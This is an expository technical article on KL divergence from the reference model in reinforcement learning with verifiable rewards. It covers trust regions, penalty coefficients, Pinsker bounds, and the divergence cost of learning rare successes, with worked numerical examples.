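# KL divergence from the reference model as a measure of trust-region violation in reinforcement learning with verifiers

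## Policies, verifiers and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. The model produces answers, the program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more probable. These changes move the model away from its starting point. Engineers usually track this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a *reference model*, typically a copy saved before training. Many training methods also penalise the divergence to keep the model close to one that already works.

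Training on hard problems may change a model more than the engineers meant to allow. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has to change a good deal before it solves the same problem half the time. Some researchers call a change beyond the intended limit a trust-region violation. Such a violation may or may not harm the model.

### One round of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model's *policy* is this distribution over responses. The *verifier* is the program that checks responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, the model must find the sum of the primes below 20, and the verifier extracts the final number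 and compares it with 77. In the second, the model must write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs the function on three inputs with known outputs. The *pass rate*, written p, is the probability that the verifier accepts a single response sampled for a given prompt.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Each training step used 32 questions, with N = 16 responses sampled for each. A rule-based verifier scored every response for correctness, and responses in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then subtracted the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divided the result by the group's standard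 deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if the verifier accepts 4 of the 16 responses, each accepted response scores about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The update adjusts the model's weights to make tokens in the positively scored responses more probable and tokens in the others less probable. The updated model then samples new responses for the next step.

When all 16 responses receive the same verdict, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes such groups as common even when the verifier is always right. On a hard problem with a pass rate of 1 in 100, a group of 16 contains no accepted response about 85% of the time, so the obvious way to get any signal is to draw more samples. The review also warns that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including *false positives*,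 which are incorrect responses that pass the check.

### KL divergence in both directions

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence is the average, over outcomes y drawn from P, of the logarithm of y's probability under P divided by its probability under the other distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

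Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, and the verifier accepts only C. The reference policy produces C 2% of the time. The table shows two ways training might change the policy.

| | Reference | After raising C | After dropping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Probability of B | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
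| D(new‖reference), nats | 0 | 1.31 | 0.43 |
| D(reference‖new), nats | 0 | 0.61 | 1.09 |

For the policy that raises C, the first divergence is 0.30 ln(0.30/0.60) + 0.19 ln(0.19/0.38) + 0.51 ln(0.51/0.02), or −0.21 − 0.13 + 1.65 = 1.31. The large term comes from C, which the new policy produces often and the reference hardly ever does. Swapping the two distributions nearly removes C from the sum, because its weight drops from 0.51 to 0.02. The total falls to 0.61, almost all of it from the halved probabilities of A and B.

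Dropping B reverses the order of the two divergences. The loss barely affects D(new‖reference), which weights B by its probability under the new policy, now almost zero. D(reference‖new) weights B by its old probability of 0.38 and is 1.09. If the new policy stopped producing B altogether and A took up its share, D(reference‖new) would be infinite, while D(new‖reference) would be only 0.48.

D(new‖reference) penalises a policy for doing things the reference rarely did, while D(reference‖new) penalises it for no longer doing things the reference did. RLVR penalties normally use D(new‖reference), which is convenient because its samples come from the model being trained. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that D(new‖reference) worked better for mathematical reasoning. The paper's tentative explanation is that D(reference‖new) keeps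 the model's outputs more varied than is useful for mathematics.

The literature often calls D(new‖reference) the "reverse" KL and D(reference‖new) the "forward" KL, but usage varies, so the order of the two arguments is the only reliable guide. *TeamTR* (2026), on training several language models to work together, follows the opposite convention, using "reverse" for the KL averaged over samples from the policy before the update.

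Most reported figures for divergence from the base model are averages over prompts as well as responses, following the standard definition used in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A policy that moves 1.31 nats on one prompt in a hundred, and not at all on the rest, has an average divergence of 0.013 nats. The average over the whole training set can therefore be small even when the policy has shifted a lot on the few hardest problems.

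### From tokens to whole responses

Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and nobody can list them all as in the table. The *chain rule* for KL divergence makes the quantity manageable. A response's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities for it is a sum, with one term per token:

ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] = Σₜ ln[π(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / ρ(yₜ | y₍<t₎)]

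Here π is the new policy, ρ the reference, yₜ the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ the tokens before it; the prompt is the same throughout. Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes D(π‖ρ) by definition. On the right, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next token alone: the result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives

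D(π‖ρ) = Σₜ E[ D(π(· | y₍<t₎) ‖ ρ(· | y₍<t₎)) ]

where E denotes the average over beginnings written by π. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives this proof in full. The general identity is textbook material; *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) summarises it as comparing one variable first and then the other, conditioned on the first.

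When D(π‖ρ) is computed token by token, the prefixes must be drawn from π, the first-named policy. Suppose a response has two tokens and the first is either X or Y. The new policy π chooses X 30% of the time and the reference ρ chooses it 40% of the time, so the divergence at the first token is about 0.02 nats. At the second token, the divergence is 0.10 nats after X and zero after Y. The divergence for the whole response is about 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.05 nats. Weighting the second term by the reference's 40% would incorrectly give 0.06 nats.

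KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a reported value means little unless one knows whether it is per token or per response and, if per token, how long the responses are. A divergence of 0.005 nats per token comes to 2.5 nats over a 500-token response, which means that a typical response from the new policy is about twelve times as probable under that policy as under the reference (e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, a geometric average). Guo and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens for most of their training, and at that length the same divergence per token would be 164 nats per response.

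Both conventions appear in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, which has one trainer for GRPO and another for an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, the penalty sums the per-token divergences over the response. The loss in its *GRPO Trainer* documentation instead averages the divergence over tokens. The same model can therefore have a divergence of 2.5 under the PPO convention and 0.005 under the GRPO convention.

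Converting between per-token and per-response divergence takes some care when responses vary in length. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens at 0.01 nats each and half have 900 tokens at 0.001. The per-response divergence is the mean of 1.0 and 0.9, or 0.95 nats. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives 0.0055 nats per token. Multiplying that by the mean length of 500 gives 2.75 nats, nearly three times too much. Pooling all the tokens before averaging gives 0.0019 nats per token, and multiplying by 500 then gives the correct 0.95.

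### Trust regions, and two distances

The term *trust region* comes from numerical optimisation. To minimise a complicated function, a trust-region method builds a simpler approximation around the current point, often a quadratic, and looks for the best step within a limited neighbourhood, called the trust region. It then compares the improvement predicted by the approximation with the actual improvement. The method can enlarge the region for the next step if the two agree well, and shrinks it if they agree poorly. After each successful step, the method builds a new approximation around the new point, so the trust region moves as well.

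Reinforcement learning uses responses sampled from one policy to estimate the reward that a slightly different policy would earn. The estimate becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge, and theorists have bounded how quickly. The policy that generated the samples for the current update is the *previous policy*, and a trust region in the original sense is a region around that policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, put an explicit KL limit on each update. PPO and GRPO replaced the limit with *clipping*. Once an update has raised the probability of a token in a well-scored response by a set proportion, say 20%, raising it further does not improve the objective. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR Else* that clipping imposes no hard bound on the KL divergence of an update or on the drift that accumulates over many updates.

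Response length also affects the KL divergence between two policies. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the chain rule to the divergence between the sampling policy and the policy being trained, and obtains a bound that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. An update that changes the policy only slightly at each token can therefore still produce a large divergence over a long chain of reasoning.

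The *reference policy* is the model from which a KL penalty measures the trained policy's divergence. The penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward, so a larger β pulls the policy more strongly toward the reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that classical PPO kept the policy near its previous iterate, whereas language model training almost always anchors it to the initial fine-tuned model. Divergence from that fixed model shows how far the policy has moved over the whole run, while divergence from the previous iterate helps indicate whether the current step is reliable.

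A series of small policy updates can produce a large total KL divergence. In the three-response example, the probability of C might rise from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and finally 0.51, with A and B shrinking in proportion. The divergence of each policy from the one before it is 0.008, 0.016, 0.034, 0.078 and 0.077 nats, so a limit of 0.1 nats per step would permit all five updates. These divergences sum to 0.21 nats, but the divergence of the last policy from the first is 1.31 nats. The total can exceed the sum because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so keeping each step small does not put a simple upper limit on the total.

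Lambert observes that many language model runs take a single gradient step per batch of samples. Clipping never applies in these runs because the policy has not changed since it generated the samples. Guo and colleagues instead generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches with one update each, so by the last update the model had already changed 15 times since it wrote the responses.

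The KL figure depends on which reference policy it is measured against. In the same run, which lasted 10,400 steps, Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement reset the divergence to zero, although the model itself had not changed. The figure therefore covers at most the last 400 steps, and measuring the total divergence requires a comparison with the fixed starting model. Huang and colleagues, who analyse both fixed and repeatedly reset references, also stress that anchoring the model is separate from correcting for reused samples, even when one saved policy could do both.

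Documentation does not always distinguish the reference policy from the previous policy. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs the divergence from each under a separate name and notes that they are not the same. But the page for its GRPO trainer says that clipping stops updates from straying too far from "the reference policy", while the formula beside that sentence has the previous policy in the denominator. The GRPO trainer also sets β to zero by default and logs the divergence from the reference only when β is nonzero, so a run on default settings does not record how far the model has moved from the reference.

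Research papers also use the term loosely. Under the heading "Trust Region Violation", *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how far a model must diverge from the reference policy to learn an answer it found only after many attempts. In the paper's derivation, the reference policy also generated the attempts, so the model's distance from the reference is the same as its distance from the policy that produced the data. The two distances differ once training continues for several rounds with a fixed reference. A large divergence from the reference then shows that the model has moved a long way, but each update may have stayed within the trust region.

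## Why a small KL divergence is thought to keep training safe

There are two separate arguments for keeping KL divergence small. The first is that a small divergence from the previous policy bounds the error in estimating a new policy's reward from the previous policy's samples. The second is that divergence from the reference policy, usually the fixed starting model, is a sign that training is discarding things the model already did well.

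### The policy improvement bound

Suppose the model has made a sign error and can flip the sign at either of two later steps. One flip gives the right answer, but a second restores the mistake. The previous policy flips at each step 10% of the time, independently, so its pass rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. In its samples, 90% of the responses that flip at the first step are correct, because the policy seldom flips again at the second. The same percentage of responses that flip at the second step are correct. An estimate that considers each step separately will therefore favour more flipping at both.

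| New probability of flipping at each step | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 18% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 146% | 18% |

The prediction in the middle column is the *surrogate objective*, the quantity that trust-region methods actually maximise. It rests on an identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. Write μ for the previous policy, π for the new one and J for expected reward. Then

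J(π) = J(μ) + Σₛ d_π(s) · A(s, π)

Here s is a partial response, d_π(s) is the probability that π writes it, and A(s, π) is the *advantage* of π's next token after s, meaning how much more likely μ would be to succeed if π chose that one token. The identity is exact, but using it requires knowing how often π reaches each partial response, and the samples come from μ. The surrogate L(π) therefore replaces d_π with d_μ, which introduces an error of Σₛ (d_π(s) − d_μ(s)) · A(s, π). *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes this error as the effect of distribution shift.

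Both factors in that error grow as π moves away from μ, so the error grows roughly with the square of the change. In the sign example, raising each flip probability by δ raises the predicted pass rate by 1.6δ, and the prediction is off by exactly 2δ². Halving the step halves the predicted gain but quarters the error, so a small enough step must raise the actual pass rate.

Kakade and Langford turned this into a guarantee for one restricted kind of update, a mixture of the old policy and another. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any update:

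J(π) ≥ L(π) − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] · α²

The constant ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The discount factor γ, below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The term α measures the size of the update as the largest *total variation distance* between the two policies' next-action distributions in any state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because the square of this distance never exceeds the KL divergence, Schulman and colleagues could replace α² with the largest KL divergence in any state.

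At π = μ the right-hand side equals J(μ), so any policy that raises it above J(μ) has a higher true reward than μ. Repeating the procedure gives a series of policies that never gets worse. The proof assumes that the advantages are known exactly, but real training has to estimate them.

The theorem uses D(previous‖new), whereas RLVR penalties normally put the new policy first. The guarantee holds in either order because, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the proof relies only on the total variation distance, which is symmetric and can be bounded by either KL divergence. The order does affect which updates fit within a given limit. Russo observes that the TRPO direction penalises a new policy for dropping actions that the old one took.

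The practical algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. The penalty coefficient that the theorem prescribes would make the steps very small, so Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the divergence. They also limited the average divergence over states, because enforcing a limit in every state is impractical, and found that the two limits performed similarly in their experiments. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that a limit on the average still caps how much reward one update can lose, though this is weaker than guaranteeing an improvement.

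The guarantee doesn't cover updates outside the trust region, but they may still be good. In the third row of the table, the pass rate nearly tripled even though the surrogate was wrong by 32 percentage points.

### What happens to the bound in long responses

Language model training usually applies no discount, because the verifier scores the response only as a whole, at the end. With γ = 1, the denominator in the TRPO bound is zero. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that the guaranteed trust region then contains only the previous policy. They conclude only that engineers have to tune the radius because the theorem no longer supplies one, not that trust regions are useless.

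Qi, Zhou and colleagues derived a version of the bound without discounting in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For responses of up to T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate's error is at most 2T(T − 1)α². The sign example has two decisions, so its bound is 4δ², twice the actual error. The bound is therefore reasonably informative for a short sequence.

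The classical bound on the error grows with the square of the response length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* considers a 4,096-token response whose next-token distributions never diverge by more than 0.0001 nats. The bound is then 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a divergence below about six billionths of a nat at every token. The paper also derives sharper bounds. In the same example, with a total divergence of 0.01 nats for the whole response, the best of them is 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known. These bounds are much smaller, but even 4.1 is too large to guarantee anything about a pass rate.

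A small average divergence also does not guarantee a small maximum. In a simple counterexample from *Trust Region Masking*, two policies differ by 1 nat after one rare beginning of a response and agree everywhere else. If that beginning has probability 0.001, the divergence for the whole response is 0.001 nats.

Qi and colleagues give a second bound that needs only averages. The error is at most four times the total variation distance, summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses. This bound grows more slowly with length, but it cannot guarantee an improvement. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most twice the same sum, so subtracting four times the sum never leaves a positive number. Like the results for average KL, the bound only limits how much performance can fall.

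PPO's ratio clipping applies the same range at every position, but a deviation at the start of a response affects everything written afterwards. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes stricter limits on early tokens.

The theorems therefore explain why small updates are safer than large ones, but they do not justify any particular KL limit for a long chain of reasoning. A run that exceeds its limit has usually passed a threshold that someone chose by experiment.

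### How much behaviour can change at a given divergence

Response length stops mattering if the question is how far the policy's behaviour can change, as opposed to how well old samples predict the new reward. The relevant result is *Pinsker's inequality*:

|π(E) − ρ(E)| ≤ √(D(π‖ρ) / 2)

The event E can be any set of responses, such as those the verifier accepts, those in French, or those containing a security flaw. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the probability of any event can differ between π and ρ by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and to 100 points at 2 nats, where the inequality no longer restricts the difference at all.

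The pass rate is the probability of an event, so Pinsker's inequality limits how far it can move for a given KL divergence. In the 4,096-token example, where the sharpest bounds on the surrogate's error were 8.2 and 4.1, the whole-response divergence was 0.01 nats, so the true pass rate cannot have changed by more than about 7 percentage points. Even if the surrogate is badly wrong about such an update, the update cannot do much harm in one step.

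The three-response example from the previous section shows how tight the inequality is. The probability of response B fell by 37 percentage points. D(new‖reference) was 0.43 nats, which limits the change to 46 points, while D(reference‖new) was 1.09 nats, which limits it to 74. Both limits hold, so the smaller divergence gives the tighter one.

The divergence in the formula is for whole responses, so the earlier example of 0.005 nats per token over 500 tokens comes to 2.5 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound. If the divergence is an average over prompts, the inequality limits only the average change.

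Pinsker's inequality also limits absolute changes in probability, not relative ones. A policy can raise the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one in 400 with a KL divergence of only 0.017 nats. This increase of a quarter of a percentage point is well within the 10 points allowed, but it makes the behaviour 2,500 times as common. That could matter a great deal for a rare and serious fault, such as a command that deletes a user's files.

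Unlike the TRPO bound, the inequality applies both to divergence from the previous policy, where it limits the effect of one update, and to divergence from the fixed starting model, where it limits the effect of the whole run. A very small divergence from the reference also limits individual updates, because total variation distance, unlike KL, obeys the triangle inequality. If two successive policies are both within 0.02 nats of the reference, no event's probability can differ between them by more than 20 percentage points. A divergence of several nats from the reference gives no such guarantee.

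### Where the penalty came from

The penalty for diverging from a fixed model has a different history from the trust region. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s, in which a controller maximises reward minus its KL divergence from some default behaviour. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to neural sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on melodies, kept a fixed copy, and used reinforcement learning to teach a second network rules of music theory without letting it diverge too far from the copy. The rules described only part of what makes a good melody, and the fixed copy supplied the rest. The paper already distinguished this penalty from those in earlier methods, which measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy.

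*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), a later study of chatbots, explains the penalty by splitting it into two terms. One rewards words to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, which keeps the text realistic. The other rewards entropy, or variety in the output, which counteracts dialogue models' tendency to repeat a few dull replies.

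Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of texts and subtracted β · ln[π(y)/ρ(y)] from its score for each response, where ρ was the fixed pretrained model. The penalty added entropy and kept the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. It was also part of how the task was defined, because labellers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The same method then spread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their responses.

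In that work, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 6 nats on one style task and 10 on another, in continuations of about 24 tokens. A divergence of 10 nats is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound on how much an event's probability can change. The penalty evidently helped, but it cannot have done so by keeping every event's probability nearly constant.

Part of this reasoning carries over poorly to RLVR. A learned reward model becomes unreliable on texts unlike those it was trained on, whereas a program that checks whether the final number is 77 is equally reliable on ordinary and bizarre responses. Verifiers also have errors, and whether a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting those errors is an empirical question.

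### The policy that a KL penalty favours

For a given reward r and coefficient β, it is possible to write down the policy that maximises the penalised objective. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Fix a prompt, and note that r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β). Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term gives

E[r] − β · D(π‖π_ref) = −β Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

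The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Call its sum Z, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Written in terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z − β · D(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*.

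Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for the optimal policy π* is Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence that a response is good, and π* is the posterior. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward measured quality perfectly, and the model would lose the variety that made it a useful language model. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain some regularities of RLHF, such as reward rising roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

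A verifier's reward is 1 or 0, which makes the optimum very simple. Every accepted response has its probability multiplied by exp(1/β)/Z and every rejected one by 1/Z. If the reference has pass rate p and the optimum has pass rate p*, then

p* / (1 − p*) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

The odds of passing the verifier rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which in Bayesian terms is the weight of evidence the objective assigns to one acceptance.

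Raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.9 takes the odds from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891. Since ln 891 is about 6.79, β has to be 1/6.79, or about 0.147. The policy's divergence from the reference on that prompt is then

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99) = 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82 nats

Two terms are enough to compute the KL divergence because the probability of every accepted response has changed by the same factor, 90, and that of every rejected response by the same factor, about 0.1.

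The accepted responses therefore keep their relative proportions. Suppose the reference model produces a sound derivation 0.6% of the time, a lucky guess 0.3% of the time and a false positive 0.1% of the time. At the optimum, these rates become 54%, 27% and 9%. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the optimum as a filter for this reason, and show that false positives make up the same share of accepted responses for every positive β. In the example, that share stays at 10%, but false positives rise from 0.1% to 9% of all responses, only because the model passes the verifier much more often.

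Filtering the reference model's responses cannot add new ones. If the reference model never produces a response that the verifier accepts, any policy that does has infinite KL divergence from the reference, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the optimal policy is then the reference model itself.

The derivation does not involve the previous policy. An algorithm that reached π* in a single update would maximise the penalised objective, but it would move 3.82 nats, far outside any ordinary trust region. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same formula for the case where the reference also generated the samples, with the sampling policy's pass rate on the prompt replacing the starting model's.

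### Why a penalty is not a hard limit

Unlike a hard limit, a KL penalty lets a policy move far from the reference model if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. At β = 0.147, each nat of divergence subtracts 0.147 from the objective. Raising the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.56 but adds 0.89 in reward, so the objective still favors the shift.

The divergence at the optimum depends on the prompt as well as on β:

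| β | Pass rate, from 0.01 | KL, nats | Pass rate, from 0.5 | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.993 | 0.65 |
| 0.147 | 0.90 | 3.82 | 0.999 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 1.000 | 0.69 |

As β falls, the divergence on the easier prompt rises gently and levels off below 0.7 nats. On the hard prompt, the policy barely changes until β reaches around 0.2, and then it changes drastically. An engineer who chose β by watching prompts of medium difficulty would have little warning of this change. For a 0/1 reward, a β of 2.5 would keep the optimal policy within 0.02 nats of the reference model on every prompt, but it would raise a 1% pass rate to only 1.5%.

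GRPO weakens the penalty further on hard prompts because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimum for this case, ignoring clipping and assuming the model can represent any policy. The exponent 1/β becomes 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is now the previous policy's pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the exponent is ten times larger, so a β of about 1.5 permits the same jump in the first round as a β of 0.147 does with unscaled rewards.

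Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and β does not determine where. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below. This steers the average divergence toward the target, but the divergence can still go far above it in a single update or on a single prompt.

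Likewise, only the optimal policy is guaranteed to keep the reference model's proportions among accepted responses, and a small β does little to enforce them. In the example with derivations, guesses and false positives, a policy that produced only lucky guesses would still pass every time, and at β = 0.001 it would score only 0.0012 below the best possible. Gradient training can easily override such a small preference because many prompts share the same weights. In experiments by Li, Pandey and Chen that trained on the verifier's reward alone, the share of false positives drifted both up and down.

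## What learning a rare success costs in KL divergence

A prompt's pass rate determines the minimum distance a policy must move to solve that prompt reliably. Consider one prompt and one round of training, where the reference policy ρ is also the previous policy and generates the samples. Assume for now that training can give the new policy any distribution over responses.

### Imitating only the accepted responses

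*Success conditioning* trains a model to imitate only its own accepted responses. In its exact form, it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and divides the probabilities of the accepted ones by p, so that they add up to 1. Every response that the new policy π₊ can produce is then 1/p times as probable as before, and the average log-ratio is simply

D(π₊‖ρ) = ln(1/p)

D(π₊‖ρ) is 2.77 nats for a pass rate of 1/16 and 4.61 nats for 1/100. Each halving of the pass rate adds 0.69 nats, so even a one-in-a-million pass rate gives a divergence of only 13.8 nats. The reverse divergence, D(ρ‖π₊), is infinite because π₊ never produces the rejected responses.

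Of all policies that always pass, the reference policy ρ conditioned on passing has the smallest D(π‖ρ), as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor*. In one of their tasks, a small network sees a handwritten digit, and any answer of the same parity counts as correct. Suppose the reference network, shown a 4, answers "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The nearest policy that always passes answers "4" 80% of the time and "2" 20% of the time, and its divergence from the reference is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always answers "2" also always passes, but its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

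The difference can be much larger for text, where a hard problem may have very many acceptable responses. If the reference policy's pass rate of 1/16 is split equally among 1,000 responses, a policy that memorises one of them has a divergence of ln 16,000, or 9.68 nats. To keep the divergence to ln 16, or 2.77 nats, the model has to generalise from the few accepted responses in its training data to all the others, and produce them in the same proportions as the reference policy.

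Russo's formula for π₊ multiplies the reference policy's probability of each next token by its chance of success after that token, divided by its chance just before. Along any accepted response, the chance of success starts at p and ends at 1, so the logarithms of these factors add up to ln(1/p). The divergence therefore comes mostly from the tokens that decide the outcome. If the right substitution in an integral raises the chance of success from 1/16 to 1/2, that one step accounts for 2.08 of the 2.77 nats. The average over a 500-token solution is only 0.0055 nats per token, so it doesn't show that the divergence is concentrated in one step.

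### The least that any method can achieve

Training usually stops short of a 100% pass rate. For a policy π that passes with probability η, the chain rule splits the divergence into two stages, first the verdict and then the response given the verdict:

D(π‖ρ) = d(η‖p) + η · D(accepted) + (1 − η) · D(rejected)

d(η‖p) = η ln(η/p) + (1 − η) ln[(1 − η)/(1 − p)]

D(accepted) is the divergence between the two policies' distributions over accepted responses, and D(rejected) is the same for rejected ones. Neither can be negative, so D(π‖ρ) is at least d(η‖p), the divergence between two coins with biases η and p. This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, by which grouping outcomes never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. Rao and colleagues use it to put a lower bound on the KL divergence required to learn a rare success.

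When the reference policy's pass rate is p = 1/16 and the new policy's is η = 0.9, the lower bound on the KL divergence is 2.18 nats. A policy meets this bound exactly if it changes only how often it passes, keeping the relative probabilities among passing responses and among failing responses the same as in the reference policy. The policy that maximises a KL-penalised 0/1 reward does this, so the 3.82 nats computed earlier is the minimum for raising a pass rate from 1% to 90%. Conditioning the reference policy on success also meets the bound, with η = 1.

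The formula counts a response as a success if the verifier accepts it, whether or not it is correct. If the verifier wrongly accepts one in 16 of the model's responses to a problem it never solves, learning those false positives requires the same 2.77 nats of KL divergence as learning correct solutions with the same pass rate.

To connect the cost with the number of samples, Rao and colleagues consider a problem that yields one accepted response in N attempts and estimate its pass rate as 1/N. For large N, the bound is then approximately

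η ln N − H(η), where H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η)

With N = 16 and η = 0.9 this gives 2.17 nats, almost the same as the exact value. Doubling N adds 0.62 nats.

One success in 16 attempts is weak evidence that the true pass rate is 1/16. Rao and colleagues also give a Bayesian version that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, which lowers the expected bound from 2.18 to 1.88 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains a result that raises the estimate instead. The paper analyses a procedure that samples until it gets an acceptable response, which produces exactly the distribution π₊. If the first acceptance comes on attempt M, then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of ln(1/p). For M = 16 it equals 3.32 nats, compared with 2.77 from assuming p = 1/16.

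The Bayesian correction averages over many prompts with an assumed spread of pass rates, while the other correction averages over repeated attempts at the same prompt. A uniform spread is probably too optimistic for a training set full of very hard problems, where a single success is more often due to luck.

### What best-of-N costs

*Best-of-N* draws N responses and keeps the one that scores highest. The literature commonly gives its divergence from the reference policy as

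ln N − (N − 1)/N

The formula assumes that all scores differ and that each individual response has very low probability. Let u be the proportion of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below u with probability u^N, so the best of them has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the best response's distribution, which is ln N + (N − 1)·E[ln u]. Under that distribution E[ln u] is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

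For N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is negligible for long responses that a reward model scores on a fine scale. It can be far off when a few answers dominate. They found that it was already loose at about 20 samples when Google's Gemma 9B model was given prompts like "What is the capital of France?" In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

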